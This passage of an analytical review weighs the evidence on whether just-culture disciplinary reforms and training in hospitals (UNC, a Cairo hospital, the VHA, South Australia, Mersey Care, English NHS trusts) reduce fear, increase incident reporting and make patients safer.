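UNC gained 17 points while the other teaching hospitals gained 2. UNC started 5 points below the average and finished 10 points above it, so a return to normal after a bad first score can't explain this rise.

The work began in July 2006, when UNC and nine other North Carolina hospitals joined a collaborative that Outcome Engineering helped to run. Mayer described it in a webinar (AHRQ, *Transcript*, 2016). UNC sent a team that included two nurse managers, two physicians, a lawyer and the director of employee relations. Before the first meeting, the team submitted about 30 anonymized disciplinary records so that outsiders could judge how the hospital actually treated its staff.

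Rewriting the disciplinary policy took two years. Mayer, who was not involved in that stage, thought the hardest part was accepting that the outcome of an error should not determine how managers respond to the person. The new policy refers 14 times to a decision algorithm, a flowchart that helps managers tell human error from at-risk and reckless behaviour. Managers must document that they used it whenever they counsel or discipline someone, and the employee sees and signs the form. The counselling form states that counselling is not corrective action. The employee relations department must join the discussions when a case approaches dismissal.

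New managers take a mandatory one-hour class and practise the algorithm on a case. UNC never created a course for frontline staff, who were supposed to learn about just culture from the way their managers treated them.

The timing partly supports that approach. Managers had their first training in early 2007, and Marx lectured there that May, yet by June 2008 the score had risen only 3 points. The largest jump, 7 points, came between June 2008 and December 2009, after the new policy took effect. This suggests that the binding rules mattered more than the lectures, although the training may have needed time to work.

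UNC's other survey scores rose too, including those for areas that a disciplinary policy doesn't directly govern. Theresa Famolaro, who managed the survey database, took this as a sign that reducing blame improves the rest of the culture. But a general improvement in management would produce the same pattern, and in 2007 UNC also launched a new strategic plan and a campaign called "Commitment to Caring". AHRQ presumably chose UNC for the webinar because its scores had risen. Scores for the other nine hospitals in the collaborative would help show whether UNC's gain was typical, but Mayer doesn't give them.

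The number of reports did not rise with the survey score. When a listener asked whether reporting had increased, Mayer said the hospital had seen no change over time, and suggested that staff had little reason to report when they rarely heard what the hospital had learned. UNC therefore has good evidence of less fear, the first step of the chain, but none of more reporting, the second. The unchanged count does not rule out a benefit, since harm may have fallen while staff reported a larger share of it.

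A later test of the survey in 25 hospitals found a similar gap between attitudes and reports. In *Advancing the Measurement of Patient Safety Culture*, Sorra, Zebrak and colleagues compared each hospital's score for response to error with the share of its staff who had reported at least two events in the past year. The correlation was -0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few hospitals. Staff who felt fairly treated tended to rate their own unit as safe, with a correlation of 0.84. But these ratings are opinions, and people who like their manager may rate everything highly.

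Sorra and colleagues, who developed the survey, also cite studies that link better scores on the original version to fewer surgical infections, hospital-acquired conditions and adverse events. These findings are more encouraging than Edwards's but do not necessarily contradict his, because a hospital can declare a just culture without its staff noticing any difference. They are also correlations, and well-run hospitals may have both happier staff and fewer infections.

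### The national survey before and after its revision

UNC's gain was far from typical. The national score for nonpunitive response was about 42% in 2007, according to Lean Blog's reading of Edwards's chart, and 45% in 2016, when it was the lowest of the survey's 12 measures.

How much the nearly flat national trend counts against just culture depends on when hospitals adopted it. If adoption had grown from almost nothing to 79% over the decade, and each adopter had gained 15 points on the rest as UNC did, the national score would have risen by about 12 points. But 70% of the Pennsylvania hospitals that answered in 2007 already claimed at least partial adoption. If they were typical, the later growth from 70% to 79% would have added only about 1 point, which is consistent with the trend. Still, more than half of staff continued to give answers that pointed to blame or did not rule it out,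 which suggests that most of the early adopters had not achieved much.

The latest national figure looks much better. *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (Tyler, Yalden and Fan, 2024) drew on data from 445 hospitals. The score for response to error was 64% among 284,036 respondents, according to *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, a summary by AONL, an organization of nurse leaders. Hospitals volunteer their data, and they do not represent all US hospitals, according to AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database*. The 2024 report is the latest listed on the database page, although AHRQ invited hospitals to submit newer results in June 2026, according to HASC's *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026).

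AHRQ changed the questionnaire between the 45% and 64% results, so the increase doesn't show that blame fell. In AHRQ's *Introducing the New SOPS Hospital Survey 2.0* (2019), Joann Sorra describes a pilot that randomly assigned staff within the same 25 hospitals to the old or the new version. The old measure gave 43% and the new one 61%. Random assignment made the groups roughly equivalent, so the 18-point gap came from the change in questionnaire. That gap is almost as large as the 19-point rise in the national score.

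Most of the gap comes from a change in the questions. The developers dropped the statement about personnel files, which 40% of staff in the pilot answered positively. They added one about whether the unit focuses on learning rather than blame (69% positive) and one about support for staff involved in errors (64%). The two statements they kept scored 53% and 50%. On the new form, the three original topics would have averaged about 48%, while the four final ones average 59%.

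Dropping the personnel-file question made sense because a just-culture policy may require managers to record errors, as UNC's does, so that they can notice when someone repeats one. Mayer said that UNC always scored about 10 to 13 points lower on this question than on the other two. The old measure therefore lowered hospitals' scores for something just culture permits, which is another reason not to treat it as a pure measure of whether the policy worked.

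The new form also lets people answer "does not apply or don't know". That raised scores by about two points on average, because some people who would otherwise have chosen the neutral middle answer are no longer counted. Wording can have a much larger effect. In an earlier pilot in 2017, the developers changed many negative statements into positive ones, and one score was 40 points higher than on the old survey. They concluded that people tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say, and restored many of the negative ones.

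A hospital that simply switched survey versions would probably see its score for response to error jump, even if its managers blamed people as much as before. A large hospital can still track its trend by giving each version to a random half of its staff in the same survey round, but AHRQ suggests this only for hospitals with at least 1,000 staff.

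## Just-culture training tested in single hospitals

A just-culture training course is quicker and cheaper than rewriting a disciplinary policy, which took UNC Medical Center two years. Researchers have surveyed hospital staff before and after several such courses. Staff gave much better answers after training in a Cairo hospital and in one of two American hospitals, but answers hardly changed in the other. Neither study counted reports or injuries. A US veterans' hospital tracked reports, deaths and complications, and its outcomes improved, but it had introduced nine other safety measures alongside the training.

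### A course for head nurses in Cairo

*From blame to learning* (Badran, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes a course for the 70 head nurses of Ain Shams Specialized Hospital, an 800-bed university hospital. The head nurses attended eight sessions of 90 to 120 minutes over a month. They learned to tell human error from at-risk and reckless behaviour, practised giving feedback without blame, filled in mock incident reports and discussed the harm that silence can cause. The 400 staff nurses in the study did not take the course but were supposed to benefit from the way their head nurses ran handovers and briefings.

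Both groups filled in questionnaires before and after the course:

| Measure | Who answered | Possible scores | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of just culture | Head nurses | 0 to 100 | 61.0 | 88.5 |
| How just the hospital's culture is | Head nurses | 27 to 189 | 72.7 | 111.2 |
| Silence about safety problems | Staff nurses | 9 to 45 | 31.8 | 19.7 |
| How often they report errors | Staff nurses | 1 to 3 | 1.45 | 2.30 |

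The silence scale has nine statements, such as one about hesitating to speak up for fear of the consequences. The average answer fell from between "sometimes" and "often" to just above "rarely". This is evidence about fear, the first step of the causal chain. The evidence on reporting, the next step, is weaker because it relies on nurses' descriptions of their own habits. Their average answer rose from between "never" and "occasionally" to a little above "occasionally".

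Badran and colleagues did not count the reports that nurses filed, so nobody can check the questionnaire answers against the hospital's records. They also did not measure investigations, corrective action or harm. They write in their abstract that reporting became more accurate, but the questionnaire did not measure accuracy.

The study also had no comparison group. The hospital was already working to meet the patient-safety requirements of Egypt's accreditation authority, and that work alone might have changed the nurses' answers. The researchers planned follow-ups immediately after the course and three months later, but they report only one set of results and don't say which follow-up it came from, so it is unclear whether the gains lasted three months.

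Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The overall score for error reporting reportedly rose from 13.4 to 17.6, but this score is the sum of the averages for five parts of the questionnaire, and the averages after the course add up to 16.6. One part measures perceived barriers to reporting, so nurses who saw fewer barriers got a lower total. The breakdown of head nurses' knowledge covers only 50 of the 70, and the effect sizes for head nurses also fit a sample of 50. If the other 20 lost interest and dropped out, the course would look more effective than it was.

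### Why answers can change when behaviour does not

A course on just culture teaches people which answers are considered good on a just-culture questionnaire. After a session on the harm caused by silence, a head nurse knows which answers her teachers hope to see, and she may give them whether or not she will react differently to the next medication error.

In Cairo, the head nurses rated their hospital on the Just Culture Assessment Tool, a questionnaire with a section on the reporting process, including whether there is time to file reports during working hours. Their score for that section rose from 12.6 to 19.7 out of 35, although the paper describes no change to the hospital's reporting process. Some head nurses may have started making time for reports, but part of the rise probably came from the course making them think better of a process that had stayed the same, or at least say they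 did.

The staff nurses' answers are more credible because they had less exposure to the course, but they still had reasons to answer favorably. The researchers explained the purpose of the study, stayed while the nurses filled in the forms, and checked the forms when the nurses handed them back. A nurse may also not want to write that she is still afraid of her manager when that manager was just taught to welcome bad news.

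The size of the improvement also calls for caution. Silence fell by 2.9 standard deviations, which would make the average nurse after the course more outspoken than over 99% of nurses before it. At UNC, a binding new policy and nine years of work moved the survey score by 17 percentage points. A month of classes may have greatly changed how nurses in Cairo behaved, including the hundreds who did not attend, but some of the improvement seems likely to come from a change in how they answered the questions.

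Training could also bias ratings downward, because a nurse who learns what fair treatment looks like may notice blame she used to take for granted and rate her hospital more harshly.

A comparison group would not fully solve this problem, because only the trained wards would learn the approved answers. Disciplinary files and reports that nurses sign about their own errors would be a better check.

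### The same training in two American hospitals

*The Association Between Organizational Culture and the Ability to Benefit* (2019) followed 172 care providers and administrators at two suburban, for-profit hospitals of similar size. They completed the Just Culture Assessment Tool before a structured training session and again six weeks after it. They also completed the Competing Values Framework, a questionnaire that sorts organizations by how they run. One hospital scored as more hierarchical (more reliant on rules and the chain of command) and the other as more "group oriented" (more focused on teamwork).

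In the group-oriented hospital, the share of answers that pointed to a problem fell by 62%. In the hierarchical hospital it fell by 0.02%.

The hierarchical hospital started with more problematic answers, so it had more room to improve, and it should have improved more if scores were only drifting back towards normal after an unusual first survey. Its flat result is also evidence against the idea that people always repeat what a course has taught them. Staff at both hospitals had the training and knew what a good answer looked like, but those at the hierarchical hospital kept describing the same problems. They may not have believed that their managers would behave differently.

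It is much less certain that hierarchy was the reason. The study surveyed 172 people but compared only two hospitals, so any other difference between them could explain the result. Perhaps managers supported the training at one hospital and ignored it at the other, or one hospital dismissed a popular nurse during the six weeks. Researchers would need to train staff at dozens of hospitals to separate the effect of hierarchy from such differences. Culture also changed at the group-oriented hospital, where scores for group culture rose after the training and scores for hierarchy fell, so whatever happened there changed the answers to both questionnaires.

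The study recommends that hospitals address their culture before they pay for just-culture training. This advice is plausible, but uncomfortable for supporters of such courses, because it implies that the hospitals with the most fear would gain the least from them. It also gives hospitals a reason to measure fear before they buy a course. Administrators and managers gave significantly fewer problematic answers than frontline staff did, so a hospital that surveyed only its managers would underestimate the problem.

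Like the staff survey in Cairo, this study tests whether training reduces fear. It provides no evidence on whether staff at the group-oriented hospital later reported more errors.

### Ten changes at one veterans' hospital

The Truman VA Medical Center in Missouri measured much more. Between January 2016 and December 2018 it piloted a programme for the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces. The programme drew on research into high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. According to *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022), it had ten components:

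- just-culture training
- training in root cause analysis, a structured way of investigating why something went wrong
- team training for clinical units, and annual simulation exercises
- daily walk-arounds by the hospital's leaders, and a monthly safety forum
- improvement projects on each unit
- annual reviews of patient safety, safety culture and the standardization of processes

The pilot compared attitudes, reports and harm at Truman with those at all VHA hospitals. Truman's safety-culture scores and reporting rates rose above those of the comparison group, and its staff reported more events that did little harm. Its standardized mortality rate and complication rate both improved significantly against the comparison group, but its rate of serious safety events did not change relative to the other hospitals.

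Serious events are harder to hide than minor ones, so this pattern suggests that staff were reporting more while the hospital's safety changed little.

The fall in mortality is more encouraging, and it doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. But a standardized mortality rate compares actual deaths with the number expected given how ill the patients were. It can fall even if no fewer patients die, because recording more of each patient's illnesses raises the expected number.

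The timing also fits poorly with a just-culture explanation, because mortality and complications began to improve immediately. Staff need time to trust a new policy, and someone then has to investigate and fix the hazards they report. An immediate improvement fits better with a faster measure, such as leaders walking the wards every day, or with a change already under way when the programme started.

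Even if the programme saved lives, the pilot cannot show how much the just-culture training contributed. Researchers would need to compare it with similar hospitals that adopted only the other nine components. They would also have to allow for components that depend on one another. Staff who no longer fear punishment may report more hazards, but this prevents few injuries if nobody knows how to investigate them, and training in root cause analysis is useless if nobody reports anything. In that case, just culture would have no separate share of the benefit, and a hospital that bought only the just-culture course might see no improvement.

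VHA then extended the approach across the country. Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework*, evaluated 139 facilities, of which 18 began in 2019, 54 in 2020 and 67 in 2021. Safety-culture scores generally rose across all the facilities. Staff at the first 18 also filed more reports overall and more close-call reports. Two years after the intervention, the ratio of close calls to adverse events had risen in both the early and the later groups. That ratio, like a count of reports, can rise without any fall in harm.

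Sawyer and colleagues drew on the staff survey and the incident-reporting system. They did not compare deaths and complications in hospitals that had begun the programme with those in hospitals still waiting, although the staggered start was a good opportunity to do so. Their results are good evidence that other hospitals can repeat Truman's gains in culture and reporting, but not that they can repeat its fall in mortality.

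### A controlled trial in South Australia

Evans, Smith and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of an intervention incident aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting*, used a proper comparison group. They studied 20 units in six South Australian hospitals and gave ten of the units a package of changes for 40 weeks. They assigned units at random in the two regional hospitals, but not in the four city hospitals, where they had trouble recruiting.

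Some staff worried that nurse managers used reports against them, so under the package reports went first to a patient safety manager, and staff learned that they could report anonymously. The researchers also taught staff what to report, cut the form from three pages to one, opened a 24-hour telephone line and sent out newsletters about what investigators had found. The package did not change any disciplinary rules.

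Gleeson, Dalton and colleagues (2019), in *Interventions to improve reporting of medication errors in hospitals*, a review of 17 studies, give the reporting rates:

| Reports per 10,000 occupied bed days | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with the package | 82.8 | 189.6 | 106.8 |
| Comparison units | 54.5 | 101.0 | 46.5 |

The difference between the two increases is 60.3 reports (95% confidence interval 23.8 to 96.8). In a before-and-after study of the first ten units alone, the whole increase of 106.8 would have appeared to be the package's effect, although the units that did not receive the package had an increase 44% as large. The comparison units may have improved because the state was training staff in root cause analysis at the time and some staff worked in both kinds of unit.

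The estimated effect depends on how one uses the comparison units, where reports rose by 85%. If reports had grown at the same rate in the units that received the package, they would have reached about 153, leaving only 36 to attribute to the package. The package probably did increase reporting, but by somewhat less than the headline figure.

The anonymous reports are the best sign that fear played a part. About 18% of them concerned the kinds of incident that often implicate a line manager, compared with 12% of signed reports. But the package also made reporting quicker, so we cannot tell from the trial how much of the increase came from reduced fear. Feedback may also have mattered. The three units that held the most feedback sessions produced more reports from doctors than the other seven combined. This fits the suspicion at UNC that staff stop reporting when they never hear what the hospital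 has learned, although units with keener doctors may have found it easier to hold the sessions.

The trial by Evans and colleagues is fairly good evidence that a hospital can get staff to report more, which is the second step of the chain. But they counted only reports and had no independent count of harm.

### What the reviews found

Controlled studies like this are rare. Of the 17 studies in the review by Gleeson and colleagues, 15 were before-and-after studies without a comparison group, one was a survey, and one was the South Australian trial. Some of the uncontrolled studies found large increases. After one American community hospital set out to build a non-punitive culture, its monthly reports of medication errors rose from 14 to 73. Background growth like that seen in South Australia would not explain a fivefold increase. But the hospital, like most of the others in the review, had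 also introduced a new reporting system, so staff may have reported more errors because the form was better.

Cochrane's *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?*, a review first published in 2012, accepted only stronger study designs: randomized trials, before-and-after studies with a comparison group, and interrupted time series, which use repeated measurements to see whether a trend changes when a reform begins. Only four studies qualified, none of them randomized. Reporting rose significantly in two, but the reviewers concluded that the evidence was too limited to guide practice.

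*How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies, 35 of which examined the effects of reporting systems. In 33 of those, the evidence suggested that particular procedures or techniques had been corrected. The review found little evidence that organizations had changed their underlying norms and policies, or that patients became safer.

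A few of the corrections look convincing. When falls turned out to be the most commonly reported adverse event at one hospital, staff began assessing patients' risk of falling, and fewer falls then caused fractures. Fractures are hard to overlook, so a change in reporting habits is unlikely to explain the drop. The study did not establish whether the drop lasted. A radiation department at Johns Hopkins hid the treatment fields not in use for a patient, and staff reported no out-of-sequence treatments afterwards.

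Training had a weaker record as a response to reports. Twelve studies described it, but only one found a direct benefit. In that study, errors fell after a British children's hospital trained its nurses to give intravenous drugs. In a Canadian hospital, teaching staff how to avoid incompatible blood transfusions did not change how often they happened. A course can go well without making patients safer, though these courses taught clinical skills rather than just-culture principles.

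Combined programmes are a recurring problem in this literature. After Trinity Health, a group of American hospitals, introduced a reporting system, its mortality rate fell by 26%, adjusted for how ill its patients were. It was also running several other improvement efforts, and its researchers conceded that they could not attribute the gains to reporting alone. Stavropoulou and colleagues nevertheless recommend making reporting part of a wider safety programme, because it seems to work best there. This is probably good advice for a hospital, but it makes the effect of reporting harder to measure.

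*Just culture in healthcare settings* (McKay, Innes and Hope, 2025) reviewed 23 empirical studies of just culture and its restorative variant and reached a more favourable view. It linked leadership support, staff training and non-punitive reporting to more reports, a better safety culture, fewer adverse events and economic benefits. But it also found that researchers defined just culture inconsistently and lacked standard measures, so the positive results do not show which version works. Positive results may also be overrepresented, because hospitals have less reason to publish when their courses achieve nothing.

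Other reviewers have asked how to introduce just culture rather than whether it reduces harm. *The Barriers and Enhancers to Trust in a Just Culture* (2022) identifies what makes staff trust the reporting process, such as a close relationship with their supervisor. *Requirements for implementing a 'just culture' within healthcare organisations* (Murray, Lee and Larson, 2023) draws on 16 articles to identify what hospitals need, including leadership.

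*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a systematic review, also provides some early evidence about the investigation step. It describes a restorative just-culture programme in which the average number of recommendations per incident rose from 1.9 to 3.9. Every incident review after the change produced at least one recommendation, compared with 78% before. This is encouraging, but there were only 19 reviews after the change, and more recommendations help patients only if the hospital carries them out.

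Researchers at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles have designed a trial that could test whether better incident reporting reduces harm. They planned to randomize 20 nursing units. In half of them, nurses would help choose which medication problems to focus on, learn to write more informative reports, and hear what the hospital plans to do about the problems. Reviewers who do not know which units received the intervention would then look for medication events in patients' records. The researchers planned to sample 1,520 hospital stays, 380 for each group in each period. If 10% of patients had such an event, the rate would have to fall by about half for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and by more after allowing for differences between units. The trial does not change the hospital's disciplinary rules, so a clear success would be evidence for better reporting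 and feedback rather than for just culture itself.

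## Mersey Care and incident reporting in England's health service

Mersey Care is a National Health Service (NHS) trust, an organization that provides mental health and community care around Liverpool. In 2016 it replaced much of its disciplinary process with restorative just culture, which starts from the people an incident has hurt rather than from the rule someone broke. The trust then investigated and suspended far fewer staff, and staff reported more incidents. Its main evaluation did not measure harm to patients. The increase in reporting does not show that patients became safer either, because English hospitals that file more incident reports have about the same death rates as hospitals that file fewer.

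### How Mersey Care responds to an incident

When Amanda Oates became Mersey Care's director of workforce in 2015, about 4% of staff faced disciplinary action each year. More than half of the investigations found no case to answer, but some of the staff they cleared had been suspended for long periods, according to *Amanda Oates, Mersey Care NHS Foundation Trust*, an interview published by the health managers' union MiP. Staff regularly lied in disciplinary hearings, and Oates came to believe they did so because they did not expect fair treatment. In a talk, *Transforming organisational culture principles and practice of restorative just culture*, Oates and the trust's chief executive, Rafferty, add that half of the trust's senior clinicians named fear, blame, shame or dismissal as barriers to openness.

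Oates turned to the work of Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia. In a conventional disciplinary process, managers ask which rule someone broke, how bad the breach was and what the consequences should be. Dekker wants them to ask who is hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. His *Restorative Just Culture Checklist* counts patients as first victims and the practitioners involved as second victims, and also covers harm to the organization and the community.

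Dekker has two main objections to sorting acts by culpability, as Marx and Reason do. The first is that people who expect to be judged will still hide or edit their story, even if any punishment would be proportionate. The second, which is harder to answer, is that whoever decides which acts are culpable gains power over the others. Dekker calls such schemes "retributive", which seems a little unfair to Marx, who wanted managers to console staff after an honest error.

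Mersey Care tried the restorative approach in its Secure Division before extending it to the rest of the trust. It froze suspensions unless there was evidence of a threat, removed judgmental language from its policies, recruited staff as just-culture "ambassadors" and held reviews within 72 hours of an incident instead of five working days. Later it wrote down a four-step procedure, Mersey Care's *Supporting Just and Learning Culture* (2020):

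1. Something happens that harms someone or could have done so. Psychological harm counts.
2. A manager stabilizes the situation, without removing anyone from their job unless safety requires it. The manager then asks Dekker's three questions and invites the staff involved to explain why their actions made sense to them at the time.
3. If this does not resolve the matter, the trust uses a "gateway" test to decide whether to investigate an individual.
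4. The manager checks whether everyone affected had a say, whether they got help with guilt and humiliation, whether the staff member could return to work, and whether the trust dealt with the wider causes.

At the gateway, the trust investigates an individual only if the answer to every applicable question is yes:

- Did a rule exist, and did people follow it in practice?
- Was the rule workable?
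- Did the person knowingly depart from it?
- Would peers with similar skills have acted very differently?
- Was suitable training available?
- Was there enough supervision?

This is still a test of culpability, and much of it resembles Reason's, including the comparison with peers. It differs mainly in coming after the questions about hurt and need, so many cases should never reach it.

The gateway could even be harsher than Marx's scheme. In one of Marx's examples, a phlebotomist knowingly labels blood tubes away from the bedside. Under the gateway, she would avoid investigation if her colleagues did the same, but could be investigated if she alone did it after good training and supervision. Marx would have her manager simply coach her if she saw no serious risk, whereas the gateway has no question about whether the person recognized the danger.

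In other cases it could be too lenient. Read literally, it would protect a drunk nurse whose manager had supervised her badly. The trust could avoid this by ruling that the supervision question did not apply, but then someone would again be deciding which conduct to excuse.

Oates dislikes decision trees, and the trust dropped the one it used at the start of the pilot. It introduced the four steps in 2019 because staff, unions and managers wanted a framework. The steps came too late to affect the results of the main evaluation, whose data end in March 2018.

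### What the 2019 evaluation measured

Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, spent nine days at the trust, where they examined its accounts and policies and interviewed senior staff. They reported these changes:

| Measure | Reported change | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary and suspension cases in two operational units | from 66 to 37 | The reform included a freeze on suspensions |
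| Reports of adverse events | up 7% to 18% a year from 2014 to 2017 | Some of this growth came before the reform |
| Requests for face-to-face counselling | from 283 to 378 a year | The trust had also advertised its staff support more |
| Sickness absence | down by 0.5 percentage points at first and 1 point by 2017 | The estimate depends on how absence would otherwise have grown |
| Staff turnover | down, with large fluctuations | The fall began in early 2015, and the trust had joined a national retention programme |

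The abstract also mentions fewer dismissals, but the paper gives no count of them, only a fall of about £700,000 in termination costs.

The fall in disciplinary cases is good evidence that managers carried out the policy, whereas many of the American hospitals that professed a just culture could not show that they had put it into practice. But managers decide whom to suspend, so they can cut suspensions without making staff less afraid or patients safer.

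The rise in reports is harder to interpret. Kaur and colleagues take it as a sign of openness because they assume that the true number of incidents stayed roughly constant. That may be right, but a safety evaluation needs to measure the number of incidents. The assumption also implies that the reform had not yet reduced incidents.

The evaluation had no comparison trust and did not measure patient harm. Two of its five authors, Oates and Rafferty, led the reform, and the director of workforce and the chief executive were among the people interviewed. A third author, Dekker, had developed the theory behind it. According to the paper, the researchers had no role in carrying out the reform, but this can't be true of Oates and Rafferty. The researchers did not interview frontline staff directly, although the trust had set out to solve the problem of fear among them. Managers' accounts are a poor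 substitute, because Oates herself had been unaware of how the disciplinary process affected people.

### How the savings were calculated

Kaur and colleagues estimated that the reform saved about £2.5 million a year, or 1% of the trust's costs. Most of this comes from a comparison of salary bills, which they corrected for inflation and for services the trust had acquired:

| Financial year | Corrected salary costs |
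|---|---|
| 2014/15 | £157 million |
| 2015/16 | £157 million |
| 2016/17 | £143 million |
| 2017/18 | £154 million |

The average for the last two years is about £8.5 million below the average for the first two. This is already an annual difference, but Kaur and colleagues appear to treat it as a two-year total and halve it to £4 million a year. They then add about £1 million for lower legal and termination costs and attribute half of the resulting £5 million to the reform. They call this conservative, but they assumed the one-half share rather than estimating it.

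The apparent error makes the saving look smaller, but a more serious weakness is that most of the difference comes from the single low year of 2016/17. By the following year, the salary bill was only £3 million below its starting level. Kaur and colleagues traced only about £50,000 a year to fewer paid suspensions and £110,000 to lower sickness costs, together 4% of the £4 million. They suggest that higher productivity accounts for part of the rest, but a hiring delay or a change in the mix of staff could produce the same pattern.

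Other accounts leave out this uncertainty. The MiP interview states that the reform saves the trust £2.5 million a year. A good-practice page from NHS England (2019) gives the trust's estimate of £1.7 million saved on clinical suspensions and "back fill" alone. Temporary cover for suspended staff might explain some of the gap between this figure and £50,000 a year, but its cost would have to be very large to explain all of it.

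The trust probably saved some money, since suspending a nurse on full pay and hiring a replacement is expensive, but the evaluation does not establish how much.

### Better for staff, unknown for patients

Later figures suggest that the fall in disciplinary cases continued. Northumbria University, which runs courses on restorative just culture with the trust, reported that investigations had fallen by 85% and suspensions by 95% by October 2020. The trust had meanwhile grown by 135%, largely by acquiring other organizations. Growth can lower the rate of disciplinary action if new staff rarely face it, but it can't explain the whole change, because the number of people disciplined also fell. According to the MiP interview, about 140 of 3,500 staff faced disciplinary action each year before the reform, compared with about 40 of 8,000 (0.5%) afterwards.

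This is a substantial benefit for the staff involved. One had told Oates about looking at a life insurance policy during the process, and others had returned to stalled careers after an investigation cleared them. Like many trusts, Mersey Care also disciplined a disproportionate number of ethnic minority staff. A trust could reasonably decide to stop treating people this way even if doing so made patients no safer.

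Harm still needs to be counted, since a trust that investigates fewer people might also leave a dangerous practitioner in place. Oates says in the talk with Rafferty that reporting rose while "the harm level is reduced", but gives no figures. If this means that a smaller share of reports involved harm, the reason could be that staff had begun to report more close calls. *Mersey Care's Journey to Restorative Just Culture* (Rafferty, 2024) compares the trust with its neighbours and shows that it filed more incident reports than they did in 2021 and 2022, but this comparison does not measure harm.

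Researchers could have tested the reform more fairly by comparing injuries from assaults, or harm found in patients' records, between divisions that changed early and those that changed late. The reform began in one division, and NHS England's *Just and learning culture central to improving care* (2021) acknowledges that some parts of the trust embraced it more than others. Researchers could also have compared Mersey Care's high-secure mental health services with those of the only two other English trusts that offer such care.

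No independent evaluation seems to have done this. The trust is still a model for others, and the Social Partnership Forum's *Creating a just and learning culture* (2025), a guide for NHS employers and unions, recommends it as a case study.

The closest thing to a replication comes from the public mental health service on Australia's Gold Coast. Turner, Sveticic and colleagues (2022), in *Restorative just culture significantly improves stakeholder inclusion, second victim experiences and quality*, surveyed about half of the service's workforce before and after the change. The share of staff who feared disciplinary action fell from 35% to 27%, and the share who trusted the organization to handle events fairly rose from 25% to 40%. The number of recommendations per incident review also doubled. The survey gains are more believable than the near-total change that nurses in Cairo reported after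 a month of classes. But the service also introduced a peer-support programme, which could explain some of the improvement.

The recommendations may have improved partly because the incidents reviewed were less serious. All 39 incidents reviewed before the change were in the most serious category, and 34 were suicides. Of the 19 reviewed afterwards, only 9 were in that category. Reviewers may find it easier to recommend improvements after a suicide attempt than after a suicide, because the patient can describe what went wrong. Auditors still rated 61% of the later recommendations as weak, down from 73%, and only 8% as strong. Weak recommendations relied on individual behaviour, such as following a new policy. Turner and colleagues, most of whom worked for the service, did not measure whether patients became safer. Dekker was again a co-author.

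The wider research has the same imbalance. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, published in September 2026, reviewed 44 studies of how organizations treat staff after an incident. Forty measured staff distress or recovery, and generally found that staff did better when the response was supportive and non-punitive. Only five measured other safety-related outcomes, and none followed staff over time to see whether such a response led them to report more. Most of the studies relied on staff's self-reports at a single point in time, so even the link between supportive responses and recovery may not be causal.

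Patients and families have also had less attention than staff, although Dekker's scheme lists them first. Of the Gold Coast reviews, 58% had a record of patients or carers being asked for their views. Rafferty says Mersey Care is now working to extend the approach to people directly harmed, "not just our staff".

### Whether English hospitals that report more are safer

England has collected incident reports nationally since 2003, so researchers can compare many trusts. The system received 250,059 reports in the first three months of 2009, and acute hospitals alone filed 1,093,091 in a year by 2013.

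The National Reporting and Learning System's *Quarterly Data Summary* (2009), which gives the first of these figures, describes consistently high reporting as a mark of highly reliable organizations. Although reporting had grown, *What is the NHS Safety Thermometer?* (2012) found limited evidence that inpatient care in England had become measurably safer over the previous decade, except for certain hospital infections.

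*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) compared reporting rates at all of England's acute hospitals with other measures of quality. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better staff-survey results on safety culture and better risk-management ratings from the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS. Reporting rates had no apparent relationship with standardized mortality. The study therefore gives the official view of high reporting some support, but only from measures of how hospitals manage safety, not of how many patients they harm.

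Hospitals also reported steadily more incidents the longer they had been connected to the national system. Some of the growth at any one trust may therefore reflect familiarity with the system, which is another reason to compare Mersey Care with other trusts.

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* repeated the analysis with 2011 data, when reporting was much more common. The typical trust filed 5.9 reports per 100 admissions. Reporting rates had a correlation of -0.01 with a standardized mortality index that includes deaths within 30 days of discharge, and 0.09 with patients' ratings of their care. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

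The full results do not support the abstract's statement that hospitals with more reports faced fewer negligence claims. The correlation between claims per bed and reporting was -0.15 (p = 0.12), and the link was weaker after the researchers adjusted for other differences between hospitals.

With about 148 trusts, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between reporting rates and mortality is roughly -0.17 to 0.15, so a strong relationship is unlikely. This does not show that candour has no effect on safety, because candid staff and dangerous care both raise the reporting rate. The mortality index is also a crude measure of safety, since other researchers found that it was only weakly related to the share of deaths that better care could have avoided.

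The same study compared reporting rates with the NHS Staff Survey, which asks staff how their trust responds to incidents:

| What staff said their trust does | Correlation with reporting rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages reporting | 0.26 | below 0.01 |
| Tells staff about incidents | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Gives feedback on changes made | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Keeps reports confidential | 0.17 | 0.04 |
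| Acts to prevent further incidents | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Treats staff involved in incidents fairly | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Punishes people involved in incidents | -0.18 | 0.03 |

Fair treatment, the central promise of just culture, had no detectable link with reporting. Trusts that punished staff more tended to report less, as expected, but punishment accounted for only about 3% of the variation between trusts. Feedback had a slightly stronger link with reporting, which fits the experience of UNC and the South Australian trial. None of these correlations is strong, and trusts that punish less may differ in other ways. In *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?*, Tasker, Jones and Brake (2023) used interviews to explore the separate question of whether staff in English hospitals experience a just culture day to day.

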